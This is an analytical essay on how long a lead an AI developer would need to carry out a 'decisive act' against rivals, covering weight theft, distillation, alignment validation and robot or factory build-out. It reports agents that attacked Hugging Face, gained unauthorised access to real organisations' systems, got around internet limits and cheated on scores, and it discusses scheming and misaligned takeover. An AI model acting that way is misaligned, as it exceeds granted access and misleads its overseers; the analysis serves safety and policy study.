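How likely a theft is depends on who attempts it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American policy research organisation RAND, describes five security levels for model weights. The first should stop amateurs, and the fifth should withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. A developer that can keep out criminals but not a determined government may have a lead of months over other companies and none over that government. According to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, California's SB 53 is the strictest law on AI cybersecurity. It requires large developers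 to report how they secure unreleased weights, which is far less than requiring the fifth level.

Distillation is slower but needs no break-in. A company collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model on them. Epoch AI estimates that this can cut the computing power a follower needs several-fold, though it calls the evidence patchy. About 4 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process) were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into smaller models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distillation, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude.

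Distilled copies are imperfect. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5%, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Epoch thinks a follower would still have to do its own large-scale training by trial and error to get good reasoning in many settings. Distillation also requires that a rival can query the model, so a developer can prevent it by keeping its system private.

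Distillation may help explain why the Chinese lag isn't longer. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the United States has ten times China's computing power and that this gives it a lead of one to two years. If distillation cuts the computing power a follower needs by a factor of three, the remaining disadvantage is a little over threefold, which by the same rule means a lag of 6 to 13 months. The measured average of seven months is near the bottom of that range. The rule is a commentator's rough estimate, so the agreement may be partly luck, and copied methods probably also shorten the lag.

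Methods spread through published work, gossip and researchers who change jobs. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months despite limited public information. But even a company that understood a new method immediately would need a training run, which might take three months.

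That is longer than leading companies have usually taken to match one another. OpenAI matched Gemini 3 Pro in 23 days, too quickly to have copied it after its release, so OpenAI's own model must already have been well advanced. Among the top companies, keeping a finished model's methods secret may therefore add little to the lead. Secrecy during development would matter more, and departing staff can do the most damage during that period. Epoch points out that researchers move in both directions, and that the richest laboratories can pay the most for them. This helps those laboratories against poorer followers but less against one another.

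### What could lengthen it

Export controls on chips directly slow China's efforts to catch up. Astral Codex Ten cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much computing power the United States and China would add in 2026. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. With smuggling at the usual rate, it would add ten times as much, and if the American government allowed sales of advanced chips, only about twice as much. These ratios cover one year's additions, so the ratio between the countries' total computing power would change more gradually. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, partly because of the controls, but is less sure about the longer term, since China may learn to make its own advanced chips.

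Controls on China don't slow a company's American rivals, which are usually closer behind. If the leading American companies pooled their chips and staff, their nearest rival would be Chinese, and the lead would grow from about three months to roughly six to nine. If pooling tripled the leader's computing power, that would add another 6 to 11 months, by the rule that a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, but only after the joint project had used the extra power to train a better model. All the leading companies would have to join, because one that stayed out would still be only about three months behind.

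Automated research could also lengthen a lead, but only if it helps the leader more than the follower. That may happen when the follower has fewer chips and so can't run as many AI researchers. Epoch AI expects that this could widen the capability gap even if the difference in computing power stays the same.

Suppose a leader is three months ahead when automation doubles its pace, while the follower becomes only 1.5 times as fast. Over the next year, the leader makes progress that would have taken 24 months at the old pace, and the follower makes 18 months' worth. The leader is then ahead by nine months of work at the old pace, which the follower can cover in six months at its new pace. The lead has doubled, but that took a year, and a theft during that year would undo it. In April 2026 Epoch judged that such gains were "maybe noticeable but not game-changing" and expected that to change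 within a few years.

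## Aligning and validating the system

A developer whose system is capable enough to stop rival developers still needs good reason to believe the system will follow the developer's instructions and do nothing else. Aligning the system means training it to behave that way, and validating it means gathering evidence that the training worked.

Developers already align and validate models before release, but they can usually fix or withdraw a model later if they missed something. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, a plan for aligning the first human-level systems, depends on being able to make such corrections. The developer audits the system by several independent methods, looks for the cause of any warning sign, rewinds the training and tries again. Once the warning signs stop, it deploys the system and keeps watching for problems that the audits missed. In a decisive act, monitoring after deployment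 would come too late, because the system would already have done something irreversible. The developer would have to collect all its evidence beforehand, while its lead was running out.

### Three targets

How long alignment and validation take depends on what the developer will trust the system to do. The least demanding target is a system that is safe for one bounded task, which means it does the job, keeps within its limits and stops. It is harder to validate a system that does safety research reliably, because people can't easily check the results and a deceptive system could hide flaws in its work. The most demanding target is a system fit for handoff, which people can trust to manage further AI development, align its own successors and make strategic decisions.

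Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suggests in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026) that the systems receiving the handoff should match top human experts in safety research and judgement. They would also have to stay aligned through the equivalent of decades of human work. They needn't be perfect at the start, since a good enough system could improve the alignment of the next one.

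A decisive act needs only the bounded-task system, which its advocates think saves a lot of work. The job has an end, so nobody has to work out what a good future looks like or trust the system's judgement for years. The system doesn't have to build successors, and the developer can concentrate its tests on one job and switch the system off afterwards. Greenblatt describes something similar, in which people trust AI systems fully with some tasks but still check or do the others.

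But limiting the task doesn't limit what the system could do. If Yudkowsky is right that no harmlessly weak system could carry out a decisive act, the developer has to trust one that could also overpower it. *Types of Handoff to AIs* defines trust handoff as the point when people could no longer stop the AIs if they turned against them. Decision handoff, when the AIs start making the decisions, may come much later. In one ending of the scenario *AI 2027*, trust handoff happens around September 2027, and for at least several months afterwards the AIs still obey the executives and politicians who give them orders. A developer that launched a decisive act would likewise still be making the decisions, but couldn't enforce them.

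So the developer could accept a system with poor long-term judgement, but not one that was secretly working against it, which researchers call scheming. Greenblatt thinks scheming accounts for a large fraction of the difficulty of a safe handoff. The bounded task saves time only on the rest. Keeping the job short may not help much either, because Greenblatt guesses that most of the remaining difficulty is in getting systems to match experts safely for any reasonable period, such as a month, and that extending that to a decade is easier.

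The developer may also need a reliable research system before it can align the system that carries out the act. *Putting up Bumpers* describes a method for aligning systems at about the level of human experts. Anthropic expects the method to start failing with systems that reason much better than people do, but hopes that by then the human-level systems will be doing much of the research into how to align stronger ones. If the act requires a strongly superhuman system, the developer would have to align the research system first and then the stronger one, so the lead time would have to cover both.

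### The roadmap's timetable

Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen's alignment roadmap (2026) supplements the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The roadmap mostly covers a worse case, in which there is no such agreement and a responsible company has a lead of 1 to 12 months. The company's leaders are willing to make large sacrifices to reduce the danger, such as slowing down for several months. Greenblatt and Larsen call the roadmap a very rough draft.

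The work has four phases. The first, preparation, has already begun and lasts until AI either triples the productivity of labour in AI research or can do virtually all of the job of a fairly senior research engineer at the company. Mitigation comes next, when the systems are useful for safety work but also capable enough for scheming to be a serious concern.

The pause begins when the systems reach what the roadmap calls Min-H, the lowest level of general ability at which a handoff could work if the systems were also aligned. They would need to be able to automate both AI research and ongoing technical safety work. The company stops increasing its systems' general capability and spends most of its lead on aligning and testing them. It then hands off to the AI systems, which manage the danger from competitors in the last phase.

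The company waits until Min-H because more capable systems do more safety work per month, so a month of lead is worth more later. It stops there because systems beyond that point would be harder to trust and, in Greenblatt and Larsen's view, wouldn't speed up the research much, since people would still have to understand the results.

The company can't use its whole lead for the pause. Greenblatt thinks well-prepared AI systems would have a better than 90% chance of managing the remaining risks if they had a small lead left, such as one month. Keeping one month in reserve, a company with a 12-month lead could pause for 11 months, one with a six-month lead could pause for five, and one with a one-month lead couldn't pause at all. Companies that have recently led the Epoch Capabilities Index had a median lead of 84 days, which would leave less than two months for the pause.

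Greenblatt and Larsen warn that their plan doesn't ensure a high degree of safety. They think a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably its most likely outcome, because the company has too little time and may have to go ahead at substantial risk to avoid a greater risk from its competitors. The 1 to 12 months are therefore the time they assume a company will have, not time they claim is enough. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, also assumes how much time is available without claiming that it is enough. That time falls from about ten years with the strongest political support to some months when only the leading company is willing to make sacrifices for safety, and to almost nothing when only a small team inside the company is.

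Min-H is also a threshold for handoff, and a decisive act may need a more capable system. If so, the developer would have to keep training past the roadmap's endpoint and validate the stronger system that results.

### How much AI labour could help

AI systems would do much of the safety research themselves. In one of the roadmap's estimates, if AI speeds up AI research by a factor of r, it speeds up safety research by

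r^0.6

A threefold speed-up in research speeds up safety work by a factor of 1.9, and a 15-fold speed-up does so by a factor of 5.1. Between those two points, the roadmap's estimate is that safety research would go about three times faster on average, so a year's work would take four months. Safety research speeds up less because its problems are less well understood and its answers are harder to check, and AI systems tend to be worse at work that is hard to grade.

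Larsen's 80% interval for the speed-up of AI research at Min-H is 5 to 100 times. If the same formula held there, safety research would be 2.6 to 16 times faster, and a year's work would take between four and a half months and about three weeks. The three-week figure is probably optimistic because, according to the roadmap, safety research will fall further behind as AI research speeds up.

These are guesses about future systems, but there is experimental evidence from present ones. In a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested how well AI agents could repair misaligned models (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, August 2026).

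They chose ten failures, including deception, flattery, leaking private information and obeying hostile instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, they picked a small open-weight model (roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters) that had plenty of room to improve. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on the model in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single processor, received a score and tried again. The agents shared their results, but they couldn't train the model on a stronger model's answers.

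The score combined three to five benchmarks and measured how much of the gap to perfect behaviour a method closed. For example, a method that raised a model from 40% to 85% closed three quarters of the gap. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. For each failure, they also hid one benchmark from the agents to see whether the improvement was real.

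The agents reduced all ten failures. The top-scoring method beat the original model every time on the hidden benchmarks, and the chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, while human researchers closed 20%.

The human figures came from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, who had up to eight hours to propose a method and covered seven of the failures. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair to the people, because they couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts. They also found that giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

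The last experiment was closer to a developer's real problem, because the weaker system had to align the stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In around 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and brought the model's alignment score to 65%. The released model, after Anthropic's full training, scores 72%. So for failures that a developer can already measure, AI labour may cut repair time to a few days.

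However, the agents could only work on failures that had a score. Chen and colleagues point out that new or rare failures have no benchmark, and that some may show up only when a system works continuously for days. They didn't test whether the repairs survive extensive further training on other tasks, which the repairs would have to do if the developer kept improving its system. Their check on general abilities could detect a collapse but not a moderate loss. Every model passed, even though scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 points in five.

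They also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods they reported came from cheating, but they warn that an agent more intent on high scores could tamper with the tests. A model with a few billion parameters is also unlikely to plan how to evade an audit, which is what a developer would fear most from a system powerful enough for a decisive act.

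### What stays slow

In 48 hours, a developer could complete 96 half-hour training runs, one after another. If a failure appeared only after a system had worked for a week, the developer couldn't finish even one test for it in that time. Ten repairs, each based on the result of the one before, would take at least ten weeks to test, however many agents were proposing them. Extra computing power would let the developer test several repairs at once, but each test would still take a week.

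Rare failures are slow to find because they take many runs to appear. If a failure occurs in a fraction p of runs, a developer needs about 3/p runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. According to Anthropic's alignment assessment of September 2026, the company searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests after Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. It found three incidents, involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. A developer would need about 70,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that rare. If each run took a day, this would take ten weeks with 1,000 runs at a time, or one week with 10,000, and the developer would have to start again after any repair.

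AI labour can produce a great many tests, but a developer can't be sure that the one it needs is among them. When Anthropic built an exercise that resembled the worst incident, the model responsible, Claude Mythos 5, took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time. A handful of runs would have exposed the problem, but before the incidents Anthropic had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

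Tests are also less informative if the system can tell that it is being tested. In Anthropic's replication, two newer models took the harmful action about 30% of the time, always after stating that the environment was simulated. It was simulated, so the replication doesn't show what they would do in a real one. During the real incident, Mythos 5 had also kept stating that its environment was simulated, despite clear evidence that it was real. Anthropic describes building alignment tests that represent how a system will behave in use as an open research problem, and running more of the existing tests wouldn't solve it.

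Repeating the tests can make them less reliable, because retraining a system until it passes may select for one that is good at passing, whether or not it is safe. *Putting up Bumpers* suggests that a developer with a full set of excellent and varied tests might go through thousands of rounds of testing and retraining without much harm, but that with only two or three tests, even a handful of rounds could let a dangerous system through. A developer in a hurry therefore can't safely save time just by running the rounds faster.

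People also have to understand the results. Greenblatt expects that people will need at least a few months to work out how to make a handoff safe, and he argues that this is the bottleneck whether the AI then works 20 or 500 times faster than a person. The developer could leave the checking to other AI systems but would first have to validate them.

Some of this work could start early. Greenblatt thinks that testing how systems behave would probably be a huge mess if people had to do it all in a few months, and a reader of his post asked why they couldn't build the tests ahead of time. They could build many of them, so that work wouldn't add to the lead time needed. But only the finished system's results count, and every failed test leads to another round of diagnosis and training.

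### Checks and repairs in 2026

In the summer of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted some of their work because of how their agents had behaved. On July 20, OpenAI found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for deployment for two weeks. Its largest planned training run was on hold for longer, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) dates the restart to August 28, 39 days after the discovery.

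Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). Finding out what had gone wrong took longer than the pause. The company disclosed three incidents on July 30, and in September it still couldn't name a single root cause. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, agreed to investigate for eight weeks, with an option to extend. In August Anthropic discovered a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January. Its audits before release hadn't shown that any of its models were misaligned to this degree.

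OpenAI's repairs proved insufficient. On September 20, a little over three weeks after the large run restarted, an agent in training got around limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). OpenAI announced a much broader pause with no end date. The Associated Press reported that month that the company would resume training when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

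Then OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The tests worked in that they stopped the release. But a bounded task mostly requires staying within an authorised scope, and OpenAI's newest model still couldn't do that reliably ten weeks after the company had traced the July attack to its own agents. A developer counting on that model for a decisive act would have had a capable system it couldn't use, and wouldn't have known how long it would take to fix.

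A decisive act would probably need more time than these pauses. Much of the work went into containing and monitoring the agents, which is easier than changing what they are inclined to do. The companies also decided for themselves when to resume, with competitors close behind. Resuming a training run takes far less confidence than starting something irreversible. But neither company had stopped all other work to focus on validation, as a developer preparing a decisive act might.

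### How long to allow

Nobody has measured how long it takes to validate a system for an irreversible action, so the figures below are judgements. The low and middle cases are based on a number of rounds, each of which consists of testing the system, finding the cause of a failure, retraining and testing again. The durations run from the start of the required lead and exclude the time needed to approve the act.

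| Case | Duration | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 weeks | Three rounds of two weeks. The task is bounded, the tests are ready in advance, and every serious failure is one the developer already knows how to measure. |
| Middle | 6 months | Six rounds of about a month. Some failures are new or appear only in long tasks, and people have to understand each repair before they trust it. |
| High | 10 years | The developer won't act until it understands alignment well enough to be confident that the system isn't scheming. |

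The two-week round in the low case comes from OpenAI's shorter pause. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that retraining might take only days, which would leave most of the two weeks for tests. The low case also assumes that the system hides nothing and that the third round of tests finds nothing new, which looks lucky after the summer of 2026.

Greenblatt's "at least a few months" fits the middle case better, as does the view of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview from July 2026, he thinks alignment is probably solvable, but not in three months. Six months is enough for rounds as long as Anthropic's pause, but a failure like the one from January could go unnoticed, since that one took more than six months to come to light.

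The ten years come from *AI 2040*, in which the world spends what 80,000 Hours calls "a cautious decade" on solving alignment and spreading the technology. AI labour wouldn't shorten the decade much, because the plan already relies on vast numbers of AI systems to do the research. The work could also take longer, because the plan lets the pause continue until alignment is solved. *Putting up Bumpers* says that a definitive solution could easily take many years. No developer has ever had a lead that long, so one that insisted on this much certainty could get it only if its rivals had already stopped.

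## Building the physical means

Unless a developer acts through software alone, it needs people or machines to act in the physical world. Some of the machines in proposed decisive acts don't exist yet, and building them would use up part of the lead. Some critics think this stage alone makes the required lead unrealistically long.

### Why construction might take too long

In the online discussion of Critch's objections, one critic who had worked on hardware and software systems said that, in their experience, thinking of a solution was probably less than 1% of the engineering effort. The critic argued that a system that thought instantly would therefore save almost no effort. Most of the work was repeatedly building something, finding that it didn't work, looking for the cause and changing the design.

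Each round of that loop can mean waiting for parts. According to the critic, standard electronic components used to take 12 to 15 weeks to arrive in bulk, and some took a year or more during the chip shortage of the early 2020s. Three rounds at the normal pace would mean 8 to 10 months of waiting, plus time for assembly and testing. The wait alone would be longer than most leads AI companies have had over one another.

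Making a new kind of product also takes new machines. The critic points out that no factory runs entirely without people, and that even highly automated ones need physical changes before they can make something different. An AI therefore couldn't start making a new product just by taking control of a factory.

Some of the necessary knowledge exists only in people's heads. In the 1960s, engineers built each F-1 rocket engine by hand, with quirks that they never wrote down. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate between Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee about when AI systems could maintain and expand their own physical infrastructure without people. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants.

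Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, replies that companies will have trained AI on much of this knowledge by then, because automating the work is profitable. She also expects very capable systems to work out unfamiliar tasks by trial and error. But trial and error is the same slow loop, so these abilities would shorten the delay without removing it.

The critic accepts that a superintelligence could eventually transform the world, and claims only that it would have to spend time building first. How much time is less clear. The 1% figure is one person's impression, and a better designer might need far fewer rounds. It could also choose parts that suppliers have in stock, or test ten versions at once. The time needed also depends on what the developer is trying to build.

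### Molecular nanotechnology

K. Eric Drexler proposed molecular nanotechnology in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and developed the physics in *Nanosystems* (1992). He imagined machines the size of large molecules that would assemble products by guiding each chemical reaction to a chosen place. Supporters point out that living cells already contain molecular machines that build copies of themselves. They expect machines made of strongly bonded materials to outperform cells, roughly as aeroplanes outperform birds, because much weaker forces hold a cell's proteins in shape.

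Self-copying machines would avoid most of the construction problem, because they wouldn't need a new factory for every increase in output. If each machine could copy itself in a day, one machine would become about a billion in thirty days, so almost all of the time would go into making the first one.

Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that a powerful AI could soon do without human industry. He expects a superintelligence to build that machine quickly, and suggests that it could start from the molecular machinery of living cells, without waiting for people to invent the first tools. In the LessWrong discussion of *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Kokotajlo treats this scenario, or something equally fast, as the upper limit on how quickly AI could transform production. At that limit, he thinks, the speed of physical or biological processes is a better guide than the speed of human industry.

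The technical doubts concern how to build the first general-purpose molecular assembler. Nobody has built one, or the tools that would make one. A sceptic in the online debates grants that some sequence of steps may lead to an assembler, but doubts that existing scientific data contain enough information to work it out in advance. In that case the AI system would have to experiment much as people do, making small parts, measuring how they behave and using the results to improve its simulations. Lee considers it plausible that the technology would take decades to develop, even with many smart AIs. Cotra answers that it is hard to put a very low probability on fast development.

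The time needed depends mostly on how many experiments have to be done one after another. If each took a week, a path of five experiments would give the developer its first machine in five weeks, while a path of 200 would take almost four years, however quickly the system interpreted each result. Running thousands of experiments in parallel would help only where one result didn't determine what to try next. Nobody knows how many experiments would have to be done in sequence, and a developer couldn't find out before it had a system capable of planning the work.

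Nanotechnology is therefore a poor basis for deciding in advance that a lead is long enough. It could be the fastest physical route or one of the slowest, and the developer might not find out which until it had used up months of its lead.

### Robots in large numbers

Robots are easier to estimate because companies already make them. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a study for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to speed up physical production in three stages. First, AI directs human workers and raises physical output tenfold within a few years. Second, robots replace the workers. They estimate that with today's physical technology and full automation of thinking work, the robots and their factories could copy themselves about once a year. The third stage is nanotechnology.

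Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gets a similar figure from US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Today's economy consumes about four-fifths of its output, partly because extra machines are useless without extra workers. If factories could also make the workers, the economy could reinvest almost all its output, which would then double roughly every year. Allowing for construction delays, Binder still gets a doubling time well under two years. If people consumed half the output, the doubling time would be 20 months. He assumes that AI can do all the work people do, but he assumes no other new technology.

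However, these doubling times describe an economy that has already automated. Binder expects that, starting from today's factories, total production would take several years to double for the first time. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again. A developer's lead of a few months would run out near the start of this process.

A short lead would also give little advantage once the fast growth began. Binder notes that in an economy that doubles yearly, a two-year head start means four times the production. At that rate, a seven-month head start means 50% more production, and one of 84 days, the recent median lead between companies, means 17% more. These figures apply only if both economies start at the same size, so a rival with a larger industrial base could still be ahead.

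In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd argues that growth could be faster. The world's car factories produce about 135 billion kilograms of vehicles a year. If they switched to 80-kilogram robots and were half as efficient, they could make nearly a billion a year. Todd thinks the conversion might take less than five years, and that superintelligent help could make it two to ten times faster, which gives a range of six months to two and a half years. Kokotajlo similarly guesses that production could reach a billion robots a year after about five years of wartime-style effort with people in charge, or about one year with superintelligence directing the work and governments removing red tape.

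Weight is a crude measure of how hard something is to make, and several readers of Todd's estimate objected that a robot has many more motors and joints per kilogram than a car. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) looked at the supply of parts instead. Companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and the world's supply of high-precision reducers, the gears between a motor and a joint, would allow about 500,000 a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could be making 5 to 10 million a year by the end of 2030. Reaching Todd's billion by the end of 2032 would then require a further hundredfold increase in two years.

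Denain and Rivière assume that humans manage everything, which is the main difference between their estimate and Kokotajlo's guess of one year. A superintelligence might design a robot that needs fewer reducers, or find a faster way to make them. Denain and Rivière also mostly leave out robots that help build more robots, though they expect this to matter only after companies have deployed many of them.

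### How long factories and wartime conversions have taken

Tesla took eight months to go from breaking ground in Shanghai to trial production of cars. Denain and Rivière consider six to nine months realistic for a new factory in China if money is no object, although most factories there take 10 to 12 months. Outside China, similar projects usually take two years or more. In the West, converting an existing plant is quicker than building a new one. Ford converted its three-million-square-foot plant in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months.

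These differences could cancel out an American developer's lead over China. If its AI were seven months ahead and its new factory took two years, a Chinese rival that started seven months later could finish its own factory first. Retrofitting might save the lead, but only if the United States had suitable plants to spare.

Chip plants take longer to build. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began building its first plant in Arizona in April 2021 and started volume production there about three and a half years later, in late 2024. A plan that required a new chip plant would therefore take longer than any lead measured so far, unless AI made construction several times faster. A design that used chips already on sale would avoid the delay.

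Wars show how fast production can rise once factories exist. Denain and Rivière collected the growth rates in the table, and the doubling times are calculated from the rates during each surge.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth during the surge | Doubling time during the surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0× | 4.65× | 5.4 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× | 5.6 months |
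| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× | 8.1 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× | 12.9 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0× | 1.7× | 15.7 months |

Even synthetic rubber production, the fastest case, would have grown by only about 42% in 84 days, and building it up from almost nothing took four years and massive government funding. Small drones are a more encouraging case for a developer with little time. During the war in Ukraine, producers started in workshops, without traditional factories, and reached an output of more than two million drones a year.

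### From new technology to military strength

Once a weapon or robot exists, an army still has to learn how to use it. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) studied how electricity changed warfare, because many people expect AI to spread through society in a similar way. The first industrial dynamos appeared in the 1870s, but electricity did not have its full effect on American manufacturing until the 1920s. Its military uses took about as long. The British navy introduced electric firing of guns in the early 1870s, and by 1914 about half its battle fleet could fire its guns together under central control.

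Armed forces have been slow to adopt new technologies for reasons other than a lack of equipment. The US Navy could have begun using radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board. Armed forces also needed electricians, but civilian companies hired many of the best. Ding and Dafoe conclude that technologies with many uses strengthen armed forces slowly and favour countries with a strong civilian industry in the technology. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use this history to question whether any country could quickly turn an AI lead into military dominance.

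The comparison fits a general military transformation better than a single decisive act. Ding and Dafoe contrast electricity with the submarine, which had few uses outside war. The US Navy introduced the first modern submarine in 1900, and all the leading navies had substantial fleets by 1913. An act that depended on one new capability would probably be more like the submarine, but thirteen years is still far longer than any AI lead.

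AI might also spread faster than electricity did because it can supply its own experts. Binder compares AI workers to newly arrived skilled labourers, who can start work without waiting for everyone else to retrain. Such workers would have solved the navy's shortage of electricians, but its captains would still have objected.

### Whole brain emulation

Arbital's example of copying fifty researchers into software depends on whole brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain in enough detail to run it on a computer. Some supporters of decisive acts prefer this route because it doesn't require attacking a rival. An aligned AI would help develop the technology, and the emulated researchers would then work on aligning more powerful systems.

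In their alignment roadmap, Greenblatt and Larsen estimate with very low confidence that emulation would take 3 to 5 years from the arrival of fairly powerful AIs. The estimate assumes huge amounts of AI labour and a massive effort that might cost trillions of dollars and use government powers to speed up the work. They consider emulation almost hopeless for a company with a lead of 1 to 12 months.

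Without powerful AI, people have expected whole brain emulation to take much longer. According to *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*, the researcher Anders Sandberg's median estimate for when it will first be available is 2064. Scientists still lack scanners with enough resolution and don't know how to interpret the scans, and they may lack the computing power to run an emulation. AI could help with all of these, but people would also want evidence that an emulation thinks and behaves like the person it came from. One supporter suggested testing the process on increasingly complex animals first, which would add steps that must be done in order.

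Emulation also wouldn't stop rivals by itself. If the emulated researchers' plan required new machines, somebody would still have to build them, however fast the researchers thought. A developer relying on emulation would therefore need either a lead of several years or an agreement that had already stopped the race. One advocate of emulation now prefers international agreements to any AI-enabled act.

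### What a government could use already

The argument about construction applies most strongly to a company that has only a data centre and wants to build a completely new machine. A government already has armed forces, factories, stocks of parts and millions of trained people. If AI helped it plan and coordinate these better, the government might achieve a great deal before building anything.

People could also do the physical work while AI made the decisions. Cotra suggests that workers with cameras and earpieces could follow an AI's instructions. Lee agrees that, if people were willing, this could work a decade or more before robots could replace them cheaply. He thinks sustaining a whole society this way would take tens of millions of people, but a single project would need far fewer. Denain and Rivière estimate that making ten million humanoid robots a year would take about 40,000 construction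 workers and 40,000 to 120,000 factory staff. A large country could find that many workers, so finishing the factories would take longer than recruiting them.

A government can also build general-purpose equipment before the AI is ready, although rivals may notice. Companies made about 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots in 2025 for other purposes. Cotra thinks humanoid robots are of little use today mainly because their software is poor. If she's right, better AI could make existing robots useful as soon as their owners installed it.

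Lee thinks the machines themselves also fall short, citing their hands, batteries and repair costs. He says a robot that breaks down every week isn't worth much. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* reports that many industrial customers expect 99.99% reliability, which allows less than an hour of downtime a year. Agility, an American robot maker, has shown this level of reliability only in specific applications. A government in a hurry could accept less reliable robots and waive unfinished safety standards, but it would need more robots and more people to repair them.

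If a government could already stop its rivals with existing forces and accept the consequences, it wouldn't need the AI. Expected retaliation usually deters it, and a better plan may not change that. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a decisive strategic advantage might require a lead big enough to undermine a rival's nuclear deterrence. If that took new equipment, the government would again have to wait for factories to build it. A company would also have to persuade a government to take part, and engineering couldn't substitute for that.

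The critic's argument makes a short lead look inadequate for any plan that depends on large numbers of new machines. It doesn't rule out plans that use existing equipment, but those plans have to work with equipment that its owners designed for other purposes.

### A worked example

Suppose an American developer wants 100,000 robots of a new design and can use one car plant as large as Ford's in Louisville. Denain and Rivière estimate that a robot factory could make about 0.09 humanoids per square foot per year. At that rate, this three-million-square-foot plant could make 270,000 a year, or 22,500 a month.

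| Stage | Duration | Finished at the end of |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 1 month | month 1 |
| Tooling: converting the plant | 8 months | month 9 |
| First output: finding and fixing faults | 3 months | month 12 |
| Volume production: making 100,000 robots | 7.5 months | halfway through month 20 |

The eight months for tooling come from the range for American conversions, and the three months for fixing faults allow time for one delivery of new parts. The other inputs are assumptions. Output rises steadily to full capacity over six months, producing 67,500 robots, and the plant then makes the remaining 32,500 in about a month and a half.

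If the AI finished the design in a day, the project would still take 18.5 months. If the design also worked the first time, it would take 15.5 months. Even then, the developer would need more than twice the seven months by which Chinese models have trailed on average.

A second plant would shorten volume production by a little over two months but wouldn't speed up any earlier stage. Two plants at full capacity would also need 3.2 million planetary reducers a year, at six per robot, which is more than the roughly three million made worldwide.

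The total time depends far more on what exists on the first day than on how fast the AI can design. If the developer had converted the plant before its system was ready and the new design suited the plant's tools, the project would take 11.5 months. If the plant was already making a suitable robot at full capacity and the AI had only to supply the software, the developer would have its 100,000 robots in about four and a half months. If it already owned the robots, it would only need to install and test the software.

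### How long to allow for each route

These ranges are judgements. They start when the system becomes capable of carrying out the act, and they exclude the time needed for validation, decisions and the act itself.

| Route | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing forces, factories and robots | none | 3 months | 1 year |
| New robots or weapons in large numbers | 6 months | 20 months | 5 years |
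| Molecular nanotechnology | 1 month | 5 years | several decades |
| Whole brain emulation | 3 years | 5 years | several decades |

For existing equipment, the middle case allows time for one delivery of new parts, and the high case allows time to convert a plant and train people to use what it makes. For new robots, six months matches both the fastest Western conversion and the fast end of Todd's range. The middle case comes from the worked example, and five years is Kokotajlo's guess for a full wartime effort led by people.

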